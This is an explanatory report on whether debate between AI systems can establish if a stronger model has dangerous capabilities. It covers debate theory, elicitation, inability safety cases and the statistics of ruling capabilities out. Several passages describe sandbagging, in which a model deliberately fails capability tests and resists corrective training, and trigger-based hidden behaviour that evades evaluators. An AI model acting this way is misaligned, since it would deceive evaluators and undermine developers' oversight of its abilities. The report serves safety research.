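# Debate between AI systems as evidence about a stronger model's dangerous abilities

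## How AI debate works and why it might be used to judge a stronger model

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a model rewarded for winning debates before a careful judge would learn to give true and useful answers, even to questions the judge could not have answered alone. Researchers now count debate as one approach to "scalable oversight", the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

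Debate might also settle questions about an existing model, including whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding an untrained person through making a weapon. Developers want to know this before they release the model, but every person and tool they can use to find out may be weaker than the model.

### One debate, step by step

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training uses a zero-sum reward, meaning that one debater's gain equals the other's loss.

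Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In their experiments, however, they assigned one debater the truth and the other a lie. If the honest debater wins even against an opponent trying hard to win, honesty is the better strategy, and a debater trained to play well should end up honest.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has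 conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

That strictness keeps debates short. A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, whereas in human competitive debating, ignoring an argument counts against a side. The points and counterpoints about a vacation form a tree far too big to show anyone, but a debate follows a single path through it. That path still gives information about the rest of the tree, because each debater chose the strongest line of attack it could find. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether an expert's opening move was good, but can watch two experts play on from it and count the points at the end.

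The two debaters are usually copies of the same model, which keeps them matched in strength. The method depends on this match because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. The debaters saw the whole picture, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time; when the debaters picked the six, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from making the dishonest debater name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without this rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games.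 The setting makes honesty easy to defend because debaters can choose misleading pixels but cannot misreport them.

### Consultancy and the honest-debater premise

To learn whether a second debater helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent replies. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the comparison to a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A simpler baseline, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses, shows the judge a proposed answer with no argument.

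Persuasive skill seems to affect judges' accuracy differently in debate and consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. This is consistent with the hope that an opponent can use persuasive skill to expose a lie.

The hope that debate can help judge a stronger model rests on the assumption that a debater telling the truth can expose a false claim well enough to win. This report calls that assumption the honest-debater premise. Irving and colleagues phrased it as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they expected the best strategy for both debaters to be telling the truth as convincingly as possible.

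The premise requires the honest debater to find the flaw and the judge to recognise it, and both can be difficult. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a true argument may start from facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The subject may also be too advanced for the judge. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters can narrow the dispute to one small inference, but that inference may still contain words the judge does not understand. Irving and colleagues admitted that this would leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides an error. More evidence on judges has since appeared, but it has not settled the matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*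 (2026) states one recent finding in its title.

### What the 2018 theorem establishes

Some of the early optimism came from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can solve the problems in the class P on its own. If one debater gives it evidence to check, it can handle the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is easy to check. For example, a completed sudoku grid is hard to produce but quick to check.

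An opponent adds more. Suppose Alice makes a statement *x* in favour of "yes" and Bob answers with *y*. Alice can force a win on question *q* exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula, and with it the power to settle harder problems. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE. This contains every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. Working out who wins a long but limited board game under perfect play belongs to it. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play by the debaters gives the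 right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute between two stronger debaters, Alice and Bob. There are 82,025 primes below 2<sup>20</sup>, which is a little over a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. The judge cannot count them, but can ask her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says 43,390 and 38,636. Her count for the lower half is correct, so Bob disputes the upper half, and Alice must split that count too. After twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, which Alice counts as prime and Bob does not. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total Alice gave and then test whether the last number is prime. Doubling the range would add only one more split.

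Bob could point to the wrong half each time because he knew the true count for every range. The theorem makes this possible by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and it also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. An actual debater may know that a long argument is false without knowing where it goes wrong, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what the judge can decide.

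They also pointed out that the halving trick can check a long simulation only if each step follows with certainty from the one before. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. This matters for claims about AI models because language models normally produce text with an element of chance, and a claim that a model can do something is usually a claim about how often it succeeds.

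*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) questions how well the theorems apply in practice, because a winning strategy for the honest side may exist without any training process being able to find it. The researchers also think that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation, which the PSPACE argument addresses, than in facts it has learned and people have not. In their model, a few wrong verdicts during training can also lead to many more mistakes. For any constant *d* greater than 1, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes when every verdict is sound, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* times *k* when *k* verdicts are corrupted. A single debate about a finished model does not compound errors in this way, though a wrong verdict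 could still put a dangerous system into use.

### Testing a model for dangerous abilities

Developers currently rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, rather than debate, to find out what their models can do. These evaluations test whether a model is near or past a level of ability that would enable severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's process in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Analysts first work out how someone might cause severe harm with a model's help. They set a threshold at the level where access to the model would significantly add to what that person could do with existing tools, then choose tasks that stand in for the harmful act. For example, a developer can check whether an AI assistant helps an amateur pass a written test on how to build a biological weapon, since it would be unethical to check whether the amateur could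 actually build one.

Some tasks are multiple-choice questions, while others require the model to do a practical job with software tools. In some, a person scores the model's free-form answers. In others, volunteers attempt something difficult with the model's help, and researchers measure how much difference it makes.

A poor result supports the claim that the model needs no special safeguards because it could not do the harm, which safety researchers call an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines the argument as one that must hold even if the model were motivated to act and nothing else prevented it. Developers already struggle to make this argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several of them released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop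 biological or chemical weapons. Companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators, but these evaluators often get limited access and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the work of drawing out what the model can do through better prompts, software tools, more computation per answer or further training. A weak score may therefore reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 project in which researchers improved a model's results on a set of cybersecurity tests by up to twenty times, partly by giving it tools and having it reason step by step. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts a finding by the evaluation group METR that, for certain tasks in which a model acts on its own, differences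 in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

Shah and colleagues aim for about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would carry out, but concede that it is unclear when testers have done enough, since there is always some way to improve the score. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That standard changes whenever someone invents a better method. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use, which means testers could miss a dangerous ability.

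### When nobody can grade the output

Even with better elicitation, someone still has to tell a good output from a bad one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that plays better than any human. Go at least has a final score, but a model might propose an unfamiliar laboratory procedure that would be reckless to try. If no available biologist can tell whether the procedure would work, an evaluator can only guess how to grade it.

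*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation the post-comprehension regime. People enter it when they lose any one of four abilities: writing questions hard enough to separate the best models, verifying the reference answers, assessing a solution as a whole, or distinguishing a hard question from a badly posed one. Using a stronger AI system as the grader can't help with the most capable model, because no stronger system exists.

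*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes a similar point with a formal model. In that model, an evaluator cannot certify anything that depends on distinctions it cannot draw, and a passing result does not show whether the evaluator was discerning enough for the task. A group of weak evaluators may still do better than any single member if some catch differences that others miss.

In a debate, a person judges specific errors that an AI system claims to have found, rather than checking a whole answer. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but if a second AI system points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can judge those lines quickly. Marro and colleagues similarly contrast certifying a fifty-page proof with checking whether one disputed step follows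 from the previous one. They caution that although a confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, an answer may still be wrong when nobody finds an error in it.

The same procedure could be applied to a dangerous ability. One debater would argue that the model can carry out some attack, the other would argue that it cannot, and the judge would rule on whatever narrow point they end up disputing. In a debate about a contract or a proof, however, the debaters have the complete text, and either can show the judge the passage in question. Irving and colleagues warned that debate needs evidence like this, which cannot itself be a lie. Debating whether a coin came up heads, for example, is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. What a model can do depends partly on attempts that nobody has made, using methods that nobody may have thought of yet, so it is unclear whether the honest-debater premise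 carries over from claims about a document or a proof to claims about a model's abilities.

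## What it means to say that a model can do something dangerous

Suppose Alice argues that a model can break into a hospital's computer network and Bob argues that it cannot. If Alice is picturing a team of specialists who have a month and can retrain the model, while Bob is picturing a teenager typing into a chat window, they may both be right. A debate is useful only if the question specifies who is trying, with what resources, and how often the attempt has to work.

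### The ability claim and its denial

An ability claim concerns a model M, a task X, an elicitation budget B and a success rate p. It is true when some elicitation method e within the budget makes the model succeed at least that often:

∃e ∈ B: P(M succeeds at X using e) ≥ p

The budget covers money, time, training data and the skill of the people doing the work. It also covers their access to the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that a person needs in order to retrain it freely. An inability claim is the denial of an ability claim, so it is true when every method within the budget falls short:

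∀e ∈ B: P(M succeeds at X using e) < p

Changing any one of these settings can make a true claim false. Suppose a model's best success rate at writing a working attack on a certain web server is 2% with only a prompt, 30% when it can also run and test its code, and 70% after fine-tuning (further training) on several hundred worked examples. If p is 50%, the model can do the task only for someone who has its weights. If p is 25%, it can also do the task for someone who only gives it the tools to run and test code. All three rates might fall to nearly zero against a better-defended server.

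Any method available on a small budget is also available on a larger one. A model that can do something on a small budget can therefore do it on a larger one, and if well-funded experts can't get a model to do something, amateurs can't either. Similarly, a model that succeeds half the time also meets any lower required success rate. The most reassuring claim of inability is that the model can't reach even a low success rate p on a large budget, but this is also the hardest claim to establish.

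The description of the task can also be ambiguous. A 50% success rate against "hospital networks" might mean that the model gets into any given network on half of its attempts, or that it always gets into half of the networks and never into the rest.

Researchers who study capability for other purposes often define it as an average. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, and warns against concluding from a single failed item that the capability is missing. These definitions suit people who want to improve a model, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If one prompt in a hundred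 works 90% of the time and the others never work, the average success rate is 0.9%, but an attacker who finds the good prompt will succeed 90% of the time.

A model that can do something dangerous still has that ability when safeguards stop it from using it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares a dangerous model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An infant is unable to steal it, but a robber in jail is only under control and could steal it after getting out. A model that refuses harmful requests, or that works under constant monitoring, is like the robber in jail. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) likewise defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

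### Five meanings of "capability"

People use "capability" in at least five senses, and a claim that is true in one may be false in another.

It is easiest to observe what a model does by default, when someone simply asks. This can be very different from what it does after elicitation, partly because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, but whether it passed the warning level depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

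Elicitation also differs from teaching. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which people can bring out by prompting a model or steering its internal activity, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. In practice, elicitation and teaching are hard to distinguish because fine-tuning can do both. Training on a handful of examples may only get a model to use a skill it already has, while many thousands of examples may teach it a new one.

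What a model can do also depends on its tools. A language model that only produces text cannot scan a network, but it may be able to if someone connects it to a program that runs its commands. Engineers call this supporting software "scaffolding". If the budget allows for better scaffolding, a true claim that a model cannot do something can become false without any change to the model.

The last meaning is uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do anyway. It is the difference between two success rates:

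uplift = P(person succeeds with M) − P(person succeeds without M)

A model can provide a lot of uplift despite performing poorly by itself, if it fixes the one step where a person is stuck. It can also ace an exam and provide little uplift, if the person could have found the same answers in a library. An uplift claim fits the definition of an ability claim if the task is, for example, to raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to 10%. Showing this directly requires a trial with volunteers rather than a test of the model alone.

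### Rare successes, expert hints and extra training

Consider a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success rate for counting a task as within a model's reach, so as to exclude "lucky guesses". That makes sense for a model that gets one chance to answer. An attacker may get many, and trying repeatedly is itself an elicitation method. If each attempt has the same independent chance q of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

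1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

With q at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. At a dollar an attempt, an attacker with $30,000 would very likely succeed. This assumes that the attacker can recognise the success among the failures and loses only the dollar on each failure. Software attacks often meet both conditions, because the attacker can test them on a private copy of the target and have a program check whether each one worked. If each attempt takes a month in a laboratory, or alerts the defender, one success in 10,000 is close to no ability. Anyone making the claim therefore has to state whether p applies to a single attempt or to the whole campaign.

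Suppose a model succeeds only when an expert gives it hints. Whether this counts depends on whether the budget includes an expert, which it does if the feared attacker is a government laboratory but not if it is an amateur working alone. The content of the hints also matters. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task under several conditions, including with no help and with correct answers to the earlier steps on which the task depends. A model that succeeds only with those answers can do the last step but not the whole job. But once someone publishes a general hint, such as advice to look for errors in how a program handles memory, any amateur can paste it into a prompt, so it fits within even the smallest budget.

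Finally, a model may succeed only after training that would teach a weaker model the same thing. Under a literal reading of the definition, both models have the ability if the budget covers the training, but the result is stronger evidence about the training data than about the stronger model. Evaluators can check for this by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model ends up just as good and is already freely available, releasing the stronger model may add little danger on that task. If the stronger model needs only a tenth as much data as the weaker one, only the stronger model has the ability at budgets that cover the smaller amount but not the larger.

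### How developers word their thresholds

Developers fix some of these settings in their safety policies and leave others open. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

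Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a much stronger team, with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses it if it lets the team do work that would otherwise require hiring one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The baseline here is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

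These thresholds mostly concern uplift, and they roughly indicate the attacker's skill and sometimes the money available. None of them states a success rate. A novice whose chance of making a weapon rises from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousand times more likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail. The words "meaningful" and "significantly" are too vague to determine whether that counts. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact about cost. One way for a model to cross it is to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

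OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do with tools, rather than uplift. One way to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. This was weaker than an ability claim because it meant only that nobody had established the inability claim. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. By then, in expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. Those successes establish the ability claim for that browser and operating system, but OpenAI still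 had to judge whether they showed an ability against "many" systems.

OpenAI also matches its elicitation effort to the attacker it expects. It tries to approximate everything that such an attacker could extract from the model, including through fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. The same model could therefore fall below a threshold if people can use it only through OpenAI's servers, but exceed it if they can download the weights.

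### The standard argument that a model cannot do it

Developers can present an inability claim as part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Clymer and colleagues set out the usual inability argument in six premises. The argument relies on a red team, a group of testers who think like attackers, and on proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one.

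| Premise | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified strategies for causing the harm with an unrestricted model. | Mostly empirical: anyone with access can read the list and check that the strategies make sense. |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies. | Open to argument: testing the real task would be dangerous. |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. | Empirical: testers run the tasks and count the successes. |
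| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability at the proxy tasks. | Partly empirical: researchers can try the method on models whose abilities they know, but must argue that it also works on this one. |
| The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use. | Open to argument: this is a forecast. |
| The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and the model itself. | Open to argument: nobody knows everything that attackers will think of. |

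The testers directly observe only that the model failed certain proxy tasks under the methods they tried. The inability claim covers the real task and every method in the budget, so most of the other premises are needed to infer the claim from the observation. Those premises are also well suited to debate. If Alice and Bob disagree about a test score, the judge can ask someone to run the test again. The judge can't use any single test to find out whether the red team overlooked an important strategy, but Alice might be able to name one it missed.

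A model's performance on a proxy task may not show whether it can do the dangerous task itself. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that spreads across the internet and earns money to keep itself running. A possible proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A model that can't do this would probably fail at the larger task, but one that can may still be far from capable of it. Passing an easy proxy therefore defeats the argument that the model is incapable without proving that it is capable. Harder proxies avoid this problem, but failing one is less reassuring because the model might still find another way to do the harm.

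*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how evaluators draw one conclusion from many such tasks. They break the dangerous ability into smaller abilities, choose tasks for each, estimate the model's chance of success at each task and combine the estimates. They usually leave some of these steps unstated. A debater could attack the conclusion by showing that the list of smaller abilities is incomplete, or that doing badly at the tested abilities does not predict doing badly at an untested one.

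The premise about fine-tuning can fail for technical reasons. Clymer and colleagues mention too little training data, training that does not converge on a good solution, and tasks that the model could do with a different strategy from the one in the examples. Balesni and colleagues illustrate the last case with a model that solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations. If testers fine-tune it on solutions that people derived with algebra, it will write fewer simulations and may score below its real ability. A more advanced model might also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities (sandbagging) and even resist the training meant to prevent this.

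Developers can make the argument less dependent on perfect testing by showing a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of a task, a better prompt or a missed strategy is less likely to make it dangerous. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training that uses more than 10% of the computation used in the model's original training. Once improvements exceed those allowances, the developer must write a new safety case. They offer this only as an illustration, but it gives debaters specific limits to argue about. Clymer and colleagues expect the whole approach to work poorly for very capable systems, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

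OpenAI used an argument of this kind when it decided that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology. It ran four proxy tests of biological design, and Astra scored below the warning level on each. For example, Astra scored 0.528 on predicting which variants of a virus's shell would assemble properly (the warning level was 0.600), and at best 0.45 on predicting which coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals (the warning level was 0.75). OpenAI ran three of the tests on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which also scored below the warning levels.

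A debate about those scores would probably be short. The warning levels and the relevance of the tests are more open to dispute. OpenAI calls the levels preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also acknowledges that one test, which concerns viruses that infect bacteria, is not directly relevant to the threat. OpenAI says that coming up with creative ideas is another likely obstacle to making a new biological weapon, alongside the design work that the four tests examine. Bob could defend the inability claim by arguing that a model this weak at design would fail even if its ideas were good. Alice could reply that a model can also reach the Critical threshold by using connected laboratory equipment to make a known threat without human help, and that this might not require designing anything new.

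## Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

Alice can show that Astra could make a known biological threat without human help by finding one method that works. Bob, who argues that it could not, has to show that every method in the elicitation budget fails, including methods that nobody has described yet. One checkable success, known as a witness, therefore proves an ability claim and refutes an inability claim, but a single failure doesn't prove inability or rule out ability.

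Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. Their example is Naptime, a 2024 project that improved a model's cybersecurity results by up to twenty times. On the CyberSecEval 2 tests, new scaffolding and several attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one common type of memory error from 5% to 100%. The 5% figure was probably a fair measurement of a weak method. Naptime's researchers needed only one better method to overturn any conclusion that the model couldn't do the task.

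Developers usually try to make "cannot" manageable by breaking it into subclaims, like the six premises that Clymer and colleagues set out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) does much the same for cyberattacks. In both arguments, the conclusion needs every subclaim to hold. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such arguments, which a single hidden error can overturn, with arguments that need only a majority of their subclaims to be true. If two-thirds of the subclaims in a majority argument are true, a sixth of all the subclaims would have to become false to overturn it. "Every method fails" is the more fragile kind of argument, and debate protocols that guard against hidden errors penalize a debater for using it.

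### Debaters with unlimited power

The asymmetry would disappear if the debaters could solve any problem. Suppose Bob falsely claims that no permitted method gets the model into a certain server. With unlimited computing power, Alice would search every method within the budget and name one that works, and the judge could have someone try it. If Bob's claim were true, any method Alice named would fail. One test would settle the debate in both cases, and if Alice named no method, the judge could safely conclude that none existed.

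The 2018 theorem applies equally to "yes" and "no" answers because denying a statement swaps each "there is" with a "for all", which amounts to the debaters trading places. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and shows that the number of places in the transcript the judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

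Real debaters have to find the method first. Suppose setting up an attack involves ten design choices with four options each. That makes 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years to try at a minute each. If only one works and the failures give no clues, Alice will miss it 99.9% of the time if she has time for only a thousand attempts. Someone who already knows the combination needs one minute. A competent Alice wouldn't search blindly, but her failure to name a method is good evidence for Bob's claim only if she searches at least as well as the attackers it is about.

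*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols for debaters with realistic limits. In one of them, Alice presents a witness and a full argument that it works, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. But the theorem guarantees the result only "given a witness", and Alice has to find one.

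If this protocol were applied to ability claims, its mistakes would all be false verdicts of "cannot". Alice can win if she has a working method, and Bob can refute whatever she presents if no method works. But if a method works and neither debater can find it, Bob wins even though his claim is false. Whether he should win by default in that case is a separate question about the debate's rules.

### How many failures it takes

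Even when everyone agrees on the method, chance affects the results. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts will usually fail the first 50. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed the same problem in surgery, where some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper reminded readers that if something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

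It follows from a short calculation. If a model's success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To rule out a success rate of 1%, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row, because a model with that rate has a slightly more than 5% chance of failing 298 times in a row. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995 failures, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes 29,956. An attacker who can make 30,000 attempts would very likely succeed at that last rate, so the evaluator has to make about as many attempts as the attacker could.

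Alice needs far fewer attempts to show that the rate is at least 1%. If the rate were lower, the chance of any success in five attempts would be below 5%, so one success in five is enough at the same level of confidence. This advantage depends on the threshold being low. At a threshold of 99%, Alice would need 299 successes in a row, while Bob would need only one failure in five. For severe harms even a low success rate matters, so Bob usually needs more attempts than Alice. If Alice tries hundreds of methods and reports the one that succeeded, the success may be luck, and the judge should ask for fresh attempts with that method.

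Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim that an AI model lacks an ability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and rejects this assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the results would be very unlikely under it. With too few attempts, the evaluator therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks the ability.

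A test that allows no successes can be too strict. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and so failing the test. If the evaluator instead plans 473 attempts and allows one success, the confidence stays at 95%, but the chance that this model passes, called the power of the test, rises from 74% to 92%.

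Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose checking the results after every attempt, instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance. Their procedure compares how well two possible success rates fit the results so far, and stops when the evidence favours one strongly enough. When the ability is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average to give the same guarantees. The saving applies to larger tests, such as those that allow for a few successes. It cannot reduce the minimum of 299, because any test that declared the rate to be below 1% after fewer straight failures would be wrong too often.

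Testing many abilities further increases the number of attempts needed. An evaluator who checks 20 abilities, with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring each one absent, could expect to make one such mistake if the model had them all at the threshold rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of abilities, which leaves 0.25% for each. At a threshold of 1%, the evaluator then needs 597 consecutive failures per ability, or nearly 12,000 attempts in all. The Simes correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard to each successive result.

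When they applied these tools to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well lack the abilities, but the evaluators made too few attempts to show it. For example, fifty straight failures rule out only success rates above about 6%, and a model with a lower rate could still succeed if users can make thousands of attempts.

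### Methods that nobody tried

All these calculations concern the method the evaluator used. Before Naptime, running the original CyberSecEval 2 test ten times as often would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

Testing a random sample of methods gives only limited evidence that a model cannot do something. Suppose an evaluator has a list of a million methods, each of which either works or doesn't, and tests 299 chosen at random. If they all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the methods on the list work. Almost 10,000 methods could still work, and an attacker needs only one. The best method may also be missing from the list.

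Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. Random sampling can certify a model's average performance over a known distribution of tasks, however the model works. It cannot in general certify a claim about every task, because the evaluator may never sample the few exceptions. If each task is a string of *n* bits and there are *M* exceptions, finding one takes on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*M* queries. With 40 bits and 1,000 exceptions, that is about a billion queries. Their theorem is about a model that seems perfect but has hidden failures, and the same counting applies to a model that seems incapable but has hidden successes. They conclude that certifying a claim about every task requires some known structure that connects the model to the tasks.

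The hidden exceptions may also be more common in use than in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave differently when a trigger is present. If the trigger appears in one test prompt in a million, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests will probably never see it, and no analysis of the outputs can make up for that. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could even build a model whose unsafe behaviour no evaluator with realistic computing power could detect without a secret key. These are worst cases, and they don't show that ordinary models hide abilities this way. Sandbagging is less exotic, and researchers have already observed it in experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It makes the 3/*n* rule useless, because a model that can deliberately fail one test can deliberately fail 299.

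Bob can reply that he has to cover only the methods in the agreed budget. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. They lose those advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important threats, and expected evaluators to do better against amateurs than against governments. An inability claim is therefore most credible when it concerns a small budget and evaluators have used a far larger one to try to refute it.

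### When the judge cannot check the witness

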